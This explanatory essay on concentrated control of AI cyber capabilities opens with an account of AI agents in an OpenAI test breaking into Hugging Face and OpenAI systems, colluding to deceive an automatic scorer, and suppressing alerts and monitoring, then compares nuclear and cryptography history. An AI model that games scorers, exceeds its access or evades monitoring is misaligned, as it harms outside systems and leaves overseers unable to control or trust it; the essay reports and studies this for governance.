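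The damage could have been much worse, because many developers build products on files they download from Hugging Face, and an attacker who altered those files could have reached them too. The agents gained permission to change some of the company's code. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released. The company also found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test, and an attacker who wanted to cause harm might have used the same access very differently.

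### How Hugging Face defended itself

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a combination of signals in its monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out serious warnings from daily alerts. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed the police. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing.

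The company then needed to work out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first sent the records to leading commercial models, whose filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would normally have taken.

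OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face with their filters off, while the filters on commercial models hindered its defence. This supports the complaint that restricted access can leave defenders worse equipped than attackers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders, but an organisation needs that permission before it is attacked. Hugging Face could manage without it because it employs AI specialists and has the computers to run a large model. A small hospital would probably have neither, and might not have noticed the intrusion.

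### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. More signs followed:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
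| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, tightened its settings and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity in the research environment | Investigated and stopped the tests |
| July 20 | Files left by the agents contained Hugging Face credentials | Told Hugging Face, and disclosed the incident publicly the next day |

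Hugging Face's last record of the attack is from July 13, so OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in a week after it had ended. During that week the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems, and on July 19 they gained administrator control of a group of its research machines. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The June 27 entry raises the most concern about the risk of a deliberate plot. Staff traced the suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and let it continue. An employee who wanted to attack outsiders could disguise the work as a similar test, and colleagues might well believe them.

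### Why the agents did it

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* as an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on the test. Agents most often joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted credentials they could share or the solutions to particular tasks.

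The agents divided up the work without a human manager. One agent with a large computing budget directed much of the research into cheating, and some others ended their own runs to gain information for the group. The agents tried many times to mislead the scorer but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Nothing in these findings points to a hidden loyalty or a wish for power. But the agents did much of the organising that human plotters would otherwise have to do, which makes a conspiracy with very few members more plausible.

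The two organisations took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, nearly all of which came from July 7 to 13. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of its planned repairs. The public therefore has independent evidence about the agents' behaviour, but relies mostly on OpenAI's own review for information about the company's conduct.

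That review traced part of the behaviour to training. In some exercises, agents that broke through the limits of their environment received the same reward as agents that did the work properly, and such behaviour became more common as training went on. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it gives to customers, the models' tendency to attack off-limits systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

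The result is reassuring about the products OpenAI sells but offers little reassurance about OpenAI as a holder, because its staff can run a model without the customer safeguards, as they did in July, and a plotter inside the company could do the same.

OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It promised several independent barriers around future tests, closer monitoring of the models' reasoning and a central team to handle incidents. The agents had run on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end their activity once it understood what was happening. A deliberate attack would be harder to stop if the people who controlled the computers had ordered it.

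### The lawsuits and investigations

State officials acted faster than Congress. According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI in August, arguing that the company could not or would not make its products safe. Alabama followed with a subpoena, which its attorney general announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

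On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

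CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents and the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The reply has some basis, since The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, but hospitals are no safer because several companies have trouble controlling their agents.

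The court has not yet ruled on California's allegations. If the state wins, companies will have a financial reason to secure their tests, whether or not they have promised to.

### Checks on the people who control the models

The proposals to restrain holders are meant to replace the check once provided by soldiers and officials who might have refused to take part. Davidson and colleagues want several independent bodies to have strong models, so that no single group has exclusive access. In the United States these could include Congress and the courts as well as the agencies under the president. A congressional committee with its own access could test what the executive's models can do and check its own systems for flaws. But each new body is another place from which a capability could leak, as one did through an Anthropic contractor in April. Giving these bodies access through the company's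 servers, without a copy of the weights, would reduce that risk.

Holders could also log every internal use of their strongest models, including use by senior managers. Logs let investigators reconstruct the July attack. The agents altered some records they could reach, but investigators did not see them change the originals behind the transcripts. Logs should therefore be kept out of reach of the models and staff whose activity they record, preferably by an outside body. Logs mainly help after the event, though, and someone has to read them in time.

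Limits on internal use could prevent some attacks. A company could require any run of a strong model without safeguards to have a written purpose, a fixed end date and approval from two people in different departments. Researchers who study autonomous agents propose a similar rule for governments, under which risky offensive operations would need a senior official's approval and a documented risk assessment. Such rules would be more reliable at stopping a rogue employee than at stopping the senior officials who grant the approvals.

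Outside auditors could check whether a company follows its own rules and look for hidden loyalties by examining its training data and testing the finished model. A loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances would be easy to miss. After the July break-in, METR urged companies to record every incident of an agent misbehaving and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. Under the companies' accord with Trump, each company hires its own auditor.

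Of these measures, outside logs and independent audits would probably do the most to protect outsiders from a company. They would do less against a president who controls the agencies that would receive the logs, appoint the auditors or prosecute the offenders. Congress, the courts and the states would then have to act, which they can do only if they know what is happening. California's lawsuit may help them find out even if it fails, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records that the voluntary accord does not require it to publish.

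## The American nuclear monopoly and the attempts to control the bomb

The AI cases of 2026 cover less than a year, which is too short to show how a sole holder behaves over time. Nuclear weapons have a longer record. From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with them, and no other country had a defence against them.

The American nuclear monopoly began when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and on Nagasaki three days later. Estimates of the dead range from about 110,000 to more than 200,000, most of them civilians. The United States did not use the weapon again in the next four years, although it faced a powerful rival in the Soviet Union and had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation.

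### A small and secret stock

The army built the first bombs under the wartime Manhattan Project. In August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which moved the design and production of bombs to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. According to *Espionage during the Manhattan Project*, part of a history of the American weapons laboratories, five appointed commissioners ran the agency and a joint committee of Congress oversaw it. The president decided whether to use a bomb.

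Few people knew how many bombs the country had. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's main author, asked in a 1949 speech whether it had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes the speech, in which he complained that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer.

The true number of American nuclear weapons was low. The official series comes from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives a higher series, which appears in a standard collection of American statistics.

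| Year | Bombs, official series | Bombs, Gartner's series | Total explosive power in megatons, official series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

Most of the growth in both series came in the last two years of the monopoly. Until then the United States could have destroyed a number of cities, but probably not the war-making power of a country as large as the Soviet Union.

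The bombs also did little for American diplomacy. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first took a hard line with the Soviet Union, but by late 1945 he had concluded that the bomb was not helping in negotiations and turned to cooperation. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, although it had no nuclear weapons. The United States responded by flying in supplies.

### Why there was no preventive war

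A preventive war is an attack on a rival before it becomes strong enough to be dangerous. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early efforts to govern the bomb, lists many Americans who wanted one, including senior generals such as Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept international control or have its atomic plants hit with American atomic bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, despite his pacifist sympathies, also wanted the United States to threaten war. One listener remembered him arguing that a war between two nuclear powers was certain to come eventually, so it was better to strike while only one side had the bomb.

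The argument depended on the monopoly being temporary. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal called the years before any rival could attack with weapons of mass destruction "our years of opportunity". A short lead in AI could create the same temptation to act before rivals catch up.

An American attack on the Soviet Union faced several obstacles. The United States had few bombs, had trouble assembling and delivering them, and did not know where many of the targets were. The Soviet Union could also have responded with conventional forces. It had kept about 175 divisions after the war, while the Western powers had roughly 775,000 soldiers on the European mainland. American planners expected a general war to leave Europe under Soviet occupation for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that such a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or even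 millions of people in allied countries, and tens of thousands of American troops.

Voters wanted soldiers brought home, and Truman gave in to that pressure. Some policymakers thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles. Many believed that alliances and economic aid could contain Soviet expansion without a war.

Another reason was complacency. American officials knew little about the Soviet programme and thought they had plenty of time. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike could have become a realistic option if officials had been more alarmed and had known where the Soviet plants were. Public support for a preventive war did not grow much until after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

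It is hard to say how much moral objections alone would have achieved, because practical obstacles made an attack look like a bad idea even to people without scruples. No treaty, court or foreign inspector restrained the United States. The Act established real but incomplete civilian control, as the air force's Strategic Air Command had operational control of the deployed bombs. Nye (2011), in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, recounts that in 1957 LeMay, who led the command, told a government adviser that he would destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. When the adviser objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied, "I don't care. It's my policy."

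Most of these obstacles would be weaker for a holder of AI cyber weapons. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, so it doesn't face the shortage that the United States faced with only thirteen bombs. A cyberattack requires neither a mobilised army nor public consent, and the attacker may hope to remain unidentified. A state that did identify the attacker could still retaliate with its armed forces, as the Soviet Union could have done, but a hospital or a small company couldn't.

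### Britain's exclusion

Britain had begun a serious bomb programme before the United States. During the war it paused the work for lack of resources and joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner, contributing its experts. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue cooperating after the war, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited officials from sharing restricted atomic information with any foreign country, including Britain.

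The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. Britain and the United States resumed close nuclear cooperation only in 1958. Exclusion from that cooperation therefore delayed Britain's bomb and made it more expensive, but did not prevent it. By comparison, the US export directive of June 2026 cut off allied users of Anthropic's models for less than three weeks.

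### Spies and the end of the monopoly

By the time Congress shut out an ally, the Soviet Union already had much of the bomb's design. Its best-known source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain had sent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Fuchs described implosion to the Soviets, which uses conventional explosives to squeeze the bomb's core until it detonates. The historian David Holloway considers this information key, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

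Two other spies at Los Alamos were Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist. *Espionage during the Manhattan Project* attributes the spies' success to weak security rather than Soviet skill. The laboratory grew too fast for proper background checks, accepted British clearances without repeating the checks, and discussed all aspects of the bomb at weekly meetings to speed up the work. It also relaxed its travel restrictions in September 1944, which made it easier for spies to meet their contacts.

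Theodore Hall passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union because he believed that an American monopoly would be dangerous, and he still defended the decision at 71. A company that restricts an AI model has to consider that some of its employees may leak it for a similar reason, believing that no company should have such power.

Sources disagree about how much time the spies saved:

| Source | Estimated time saved |
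|---|---|
| *Espionage during the Manhattan Project* | Three to five years |
| Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, in 1950 | One to two years |
| Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist | One or two years at most |
| A recent estimate | Six months to two years |

Dean's estimate appeared in the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Flerov's in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), and the recent one in History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. A CIA review of a biography of Fuchs calls the first Soviet test the "direct result" of espionage. This can be true even if the estimates are right, since the Soviet Union could copy a stolen design that it didn't strictly need. Flerov had a reason to play down the spies' part, but Dean, an American official, did not, and they agreed. It seems most likely that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years,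 so without the spies the monopoly would probably have ended around 1950 or 1951.

The American government also helped the Soviet Union by accident. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the bomb worked and was developed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, supported publication to justify the project's cost and to define what people could discuss in public. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies, though Groves had thought it would be of little use to the Soviet Union. Groves also cut a passage about an unexpected reactor problem from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and found what he wanted to hide.

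The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Five days later an American aircraft collected radioactive dust east of the Kamchatka Peninsula, and a laboratory in California worked out the date of the explosion from the decay of the particles. Truman announced the test on September 23. The test surprised most American planners. Groves had once compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. But in September 1944 the government science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned that others could catch up within four years.

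### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

While it still had the monopoly, the United States offered to give it up. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, separate from the American commission of the same name, to study international control. Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to lead a committee on what the United States should propose. Acheson worked with David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the detailed plan by March.

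The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. A uranium mine or a reactor can be used for either power or bombs, so an inspector visiting a nationally owned plant would have to guess what its owner intended. They therefore proposed banning national ownership of dangerous plants, so that any nationally owned one an inspector found would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

The plan would have worked roughly as follows:

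1. Countries set up an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations.
2. They exchange information about their atomic facilities in stages.
3. The Authority takes over all uranium mining, refining and other dangerous work, including existing American plants.
4. Countries keep their own power stations and research laboratories, which the Authority licenses, inspects and supplies with fuel.
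5. The United States hands over its bombs at the end.

The Authority would have spread its plants among several countries so that, if the system collapsed, no country would have all of them and each could hope to protect itself. The consultants wrongly assumed that the Authority could supply "denatured" fuel, treated so that nobody could use it in a bomb.

The order of the plan's steps favoured the United States, which would have kept its bombs until the last stage. The plan also set no date for the United States to stop making more.

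### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's work. On June 14, 1946, he presented a harsher version of the plan and told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

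Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which could include an atomic attack. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for atomic matters so that the Soviet Union could not block a punishment. He also wanted to leave mining and refining to private companies under international inspection. Most importantly, he insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once an adequate control system was working.

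Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace criticised the plan to Truman. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue negotiating. The survey would also have removed some of the Soviet Union's protection against a preventive strike while American bombs remained in place, because such a strike was impractical partly for lack of known targets.

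On June 19 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns dangerous plants? | An international authority, which also owns the mines | An international authority, but private companies do the mining and refining | Each country |
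| Who checks? | The authority, which licenses and inspects civilian plants | The authority, after a survey of Soviet resources | A UN committee under the Security Council |
| Who punishes violators? | No automatic punishment | Other countries, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws; the veto remains |
| Who gives something up first? | Both sides share information in stages; American bombs go last | The Soviet Union, by revealing its resources | The United States, by destroying its bombs |

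In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the plan because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The commission continued without result until the United Nations dissolved it in 1952, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts.

### Why international control failed

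Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The most basic was that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union. Stalin opposed allowing foreign inspectors, whose findings could have guided American bombers, onto Soviet territory.

Neither side wanted an agreement enough to accept such a risk. American commanders relied on the bomb to make up for a smaller army, and many officials thought they could stay ahead in any arms race. Stalin had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

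Baruch's long fight over the veto was largely irrelevant, because if a country had broken the treaty, the others could have gone to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved. But after telling the American public how important the veto was, he could hardly compromise on it.

Some historians suspect he designed the plan to fail. If so, its failure is weaker evidence that international control was impossible, because nobody had offered the Soviet Union terms it could accept. Zaidi and Dafoe still doubt that a better plan or better diplomacy would have worked. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a Soviet Union content with junior status. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

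### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By then the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in keeping the number of nuclear powers small. In 1968 they and many other countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides its members into two legal classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, however advanced its technology.

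The five holders agreed not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others build them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire the weapons and to accept international inspections of their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to civilian nuclear power and could expect help with it.

Nye calls the Baruch Plan a total non-starter and says the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because it mainly restricted third parties, so both superpowers gained and neither had to disarm first. The treaty requires little of the nuclear powers. Their promise to negotiate disarmament has no deadline, and they do not have to admit inspectors. Any member can withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

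Civilian cooperation could also help a country get a bomb. Nye points out that American promotion of nuclear energy in the 1950s created a lobby that helped India obtain the material for its 1974 explosion. Still, for decades the treaty got most countries to accept foreign inspectors, which the Baruch Plan never did.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, compared with less than 1 per cent in natural uranium.

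The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the threshold allows for some loss during manufacture. Critics consider it too high because a skilled designer can make a bomb with less.

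Plant operators must keep accounts, much as a bank does, and inspectors check them against their own measurements:

*missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40. It should have 110 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 109.5, half a kilogram is missing. That is far below 8 kilograms and may be only measurement error or dust stuck in the pipes.

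Large plants are harder to check. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 per cent, its records could be off by 80 kilograms, ten times the threshold. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and frequent visits. For material that someone could quickly turn into a weapon, the agency aims to detect a loss of one significant quantity within about a month.

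This system can miss material that a country never declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a treaty member, had run a secret weapons programme. The agency then wrote a stronger agreement that gives its staff wider access, but countries can choose whether to accept it.

### Does the nuclear comparison fit AI cyber weapons?

Nye compared nuclear and computer weapons in 2011 and found large differences. A nuclear war could destroy civilisation, while the loss of computer networks would mean a severe economic setback. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but an intrusion may go unnoticed for months and be hard to trace. Computer attacks can also do damage in small doses. The lack of a clear line makes restraint harder, because a rule against use is much easier to maintain when any use is obvious. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Nye argued that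 nuclear comparisons mislead because states try to prevent every nuclear attack but do not expect to prevent every cyberattack.

Nye also saw similarities, such as the attacker's advantage and the difficulty governments have in understanding a new weapon. The two superpowers took more than twenty years to reach their first important agreements, and governments may not have that long with AI, given how quickly models improve.

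An AI monopoly would be much easier to end by theft than the nuclear one. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and make its own plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights would have no comparable work to do. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) notes that spreading an existing model costs next to nothing, whereas setting up a biological weapons laboratory is expensive. Even without theft, rivals in AI catch up within months instead of years.

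However, outsiders today are better off in one respect, because the owner of a computer system can often patch the flaw that an attacker wants to use, whereas no country in 1947 could make its cities immune to an atomic bomb.

Several people have proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority that could inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects. Studies of the idea include *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from earlier security agreements. Inspectors would need something to count, but most of a cyber stock consists of files, which leave no trace like the radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet test.

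Computing hardware is AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that house them use enough electricity to be hard to hide. An agency could keep accounts of chips, as is done for plutonium, and require developers to report any training run above a set amount of computing.

Accounting for AI chips would work less well than accounting for plutonium. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so a threshold of 8 kilograms can remain in place for decades. The computing needed to reach a given ability falls as methods improve, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and watching more companies. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so regulators tracking chips could notice someone building a new model but would probably miss a gang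 using a stolen one. Ordinary businesses also depend on these chips, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe observe that governments could control the nuclear supply chain with relatively little disruption to industry.

The political obstacles of 1946 would return as well. Inspectors in an AI company's data centre might learn trade secrets or find weaknesses that a rival state could use, a risk like the one Stalin feared from foreign visitors to Soviet plants. Governments would also have to agree on whether the leading country or those behind it should slow down first. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers who study the Baruch Plan tend to draw cautionary lessons from it. Signore Galilei thinks targeted, partial enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology.

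An agreement aimed at third parties has better prospects. Nye suggested that states begin with the threat from criminals and terrorists, accept responsibility for attacks that pass through their territory, and help each other investigate. The United States and China could both gain from that without giving up any models. An agreement closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty would also have to stop strong models from spreading, which would be much harder to negotiate. Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models, and China would have little reason to stop them unless it got something in return, such as guaranteed access to advanced chips.

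## Government secrecy and controls over cryptography

Cryptography is a closer parallel to AI cyber weapons than nuclear weapons are, in that inspectors can weigh plutonium but cannot count the copies of a mathematical method, which others may also discover independently. Cryptography is also dual-use, since the encryption that protects a bank's payments can hide a spy's reports. From the 1970s until 2000, the American and British governments tried to keep the best cryptography to themselves, first through secrecy and later through pressure on researchers and export controls.

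### The secret invention of public-key encryption

In the 1960s an army that wanted to send coded messages first had to deliver a secret key to everyone who would receive them. Experts thought this was unavoidable, because a receiver without a secret seemed unable to read any more than an eavesdropper could. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, realised that strangers could communicate securely if the receiver took part in the encryption. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he credits a wartime Bell Telephone report on secure phone calls. The person receiving a call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, which only that person could do. Ellis set out a proof of his idea in a secret report in January 1970.

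Ellis knew too little number theory to make the idea practical, but his colleague Clifford Cocks did so in November 1973. In Cocks's method, as in RSA, the receiver gives the sender the product of two large primes to encrypt with and keeps the primes secret. Two months later Malcolm Williamson proposed a different method, and he later found a simple way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap.

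The NSA also knew of this work, and neither agency told the public. In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, working independently, published the general idea. In November they published a way of agreeing on a key that was almost identical to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described RSA in April 1977, and Cocks's method was a special case of it.

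In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's account from the NSA's historical centre, reports that they solved the problem the next month. Ellis understood the subject better than almost anyone but misjudged how close his rivals were, as American planners had misjudged the Soviet bomb. By October an NSA official had concluded in a memo that the secret was out.

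GCHQ did not reveal its own part until December 1997, a month after Ellis died and 21 years after its exclusivity ended. During the exclusive years, the secrecy denied outsiders a means of defence, though this probably did little harm. Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), for a Stanford Magazine history of the dispute, that almost nobody except governments and drug dealers was buying encryption at the time.

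### The attack that IBM and the NSA kept quiet

A second secret of the 1970s was a way of breaking ciphers. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became a national standard in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and in each round it mixes in part of the secret key and looks up the result in eight tables.

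IBM's team knew of the attack now called differential cryptanalysis while designing DES. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way. The cipher mixes the same key into both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. Certain differences going into the cipher's lookup tables tend to produce certain differences coming out. By following the most likely differences through the cipher's rounds, the attacker can work out parts of the key.

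*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains how the design team, which included Coppersmith, defended the cipher. The team chose tables in which a given difference between two inputs would produce any particular difference between the outputs at most a quarter of the time. They also linked the rounds so that any pattern of differences had to pass through many tables. At those odds, a pattern that passes through 20 tables holds at most about once in a trillion attempts. The best published attack of this type therefore needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, more than a million gigabytes, and the victim's own machine has to encrypt them all.

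IBM published the cipher in full but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the NSA, the company decided that publishing those reasons would reveal an attack useful against many ciphers, and that the United States would then lose an advantage over other countries. Researchers did not publish the attack until 1990.

| Secret capability | Who had it, and when | Open publication | Exclusivity period |
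|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, January 1970 | June 1976 | About 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption with the product of two primes | GCHQ, November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | GCHQ, after January 1974 | November 1976 | Less than 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

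The last figure is slightly too high, because Shamir and Eli Biham had been working on the attack since 1988, but it still far exceeds the others. One likely reason is that few people outside government were trying to break ciphers. Even in 1982, the field had only a few dozen researchers, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). AI models remove that shortage, so a holder today should not expect 16 years.

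Many people suspected that the unexplained tables hid a trap door. Coppersmith replies that their undisclosed design made the cipher stronger, and although he was defending his own work, the later attacks support him. But the NSA did weaken DES by pushing for a shorter key. Corrigan-Gibbs reports from declassified documents that the agency wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the compromise made it 256 times easier to find the key by trying them all. Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had tampered with the standard. He later said the aim had been to protect people and companies from everyone except a country willing to make a dedicated effort.

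DES users were safe from differential cryptanalysis before they had heard of it, because someone who knew of the attack had helped design the cipher. Users of other ciphers lacked this protection. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL without knowing about the attack, and in 1990 a researcher used the technique against FEAL.

### Pressure on researchers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to the professional society to warn that publishing research on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Inman denied that the agency was trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

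Hellman and two of his students were due to present papers at the society's conference at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but could not rule out prosecution. He told Hellman that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. He also advised against letting the students speak, since they were not university employees and a long court case would hurt them more. Hellman gave their talks while they stood beside him, and the government took no action.

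The government used the law against inventors. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep its principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reasons or end date and did not say how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

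Wallerstein sets out the NSA's serious reasons for concern. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency could not break, or learn from published research that their existing codes were weak. Publication might also help them attack American codes. The United States kept coding equipment in service for decades, and in 1982 the NSA was designing some that it expected to use until 2030. But American businesses were coming to depend on electronic communication, and too much secrecy could leave them open to fraud and sabotage.

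Inman visited researchers in California to find out why they cared about cryptography, and learned that they expected businesses to need it for their computers. He then sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted more military control over trade or universities. The NSA also reviewed grant proposals sent to the National Science Foundation. In 1980 it warned that publishing the results of projects by Rivest and Adleman would harm national security, and suggested that they ask the NSA about funding instead. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify the work, and the foundation eventually paid for both projects. The NSA had earlier approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA, because the proposal was too general for the agency's reviewers to see the danger.

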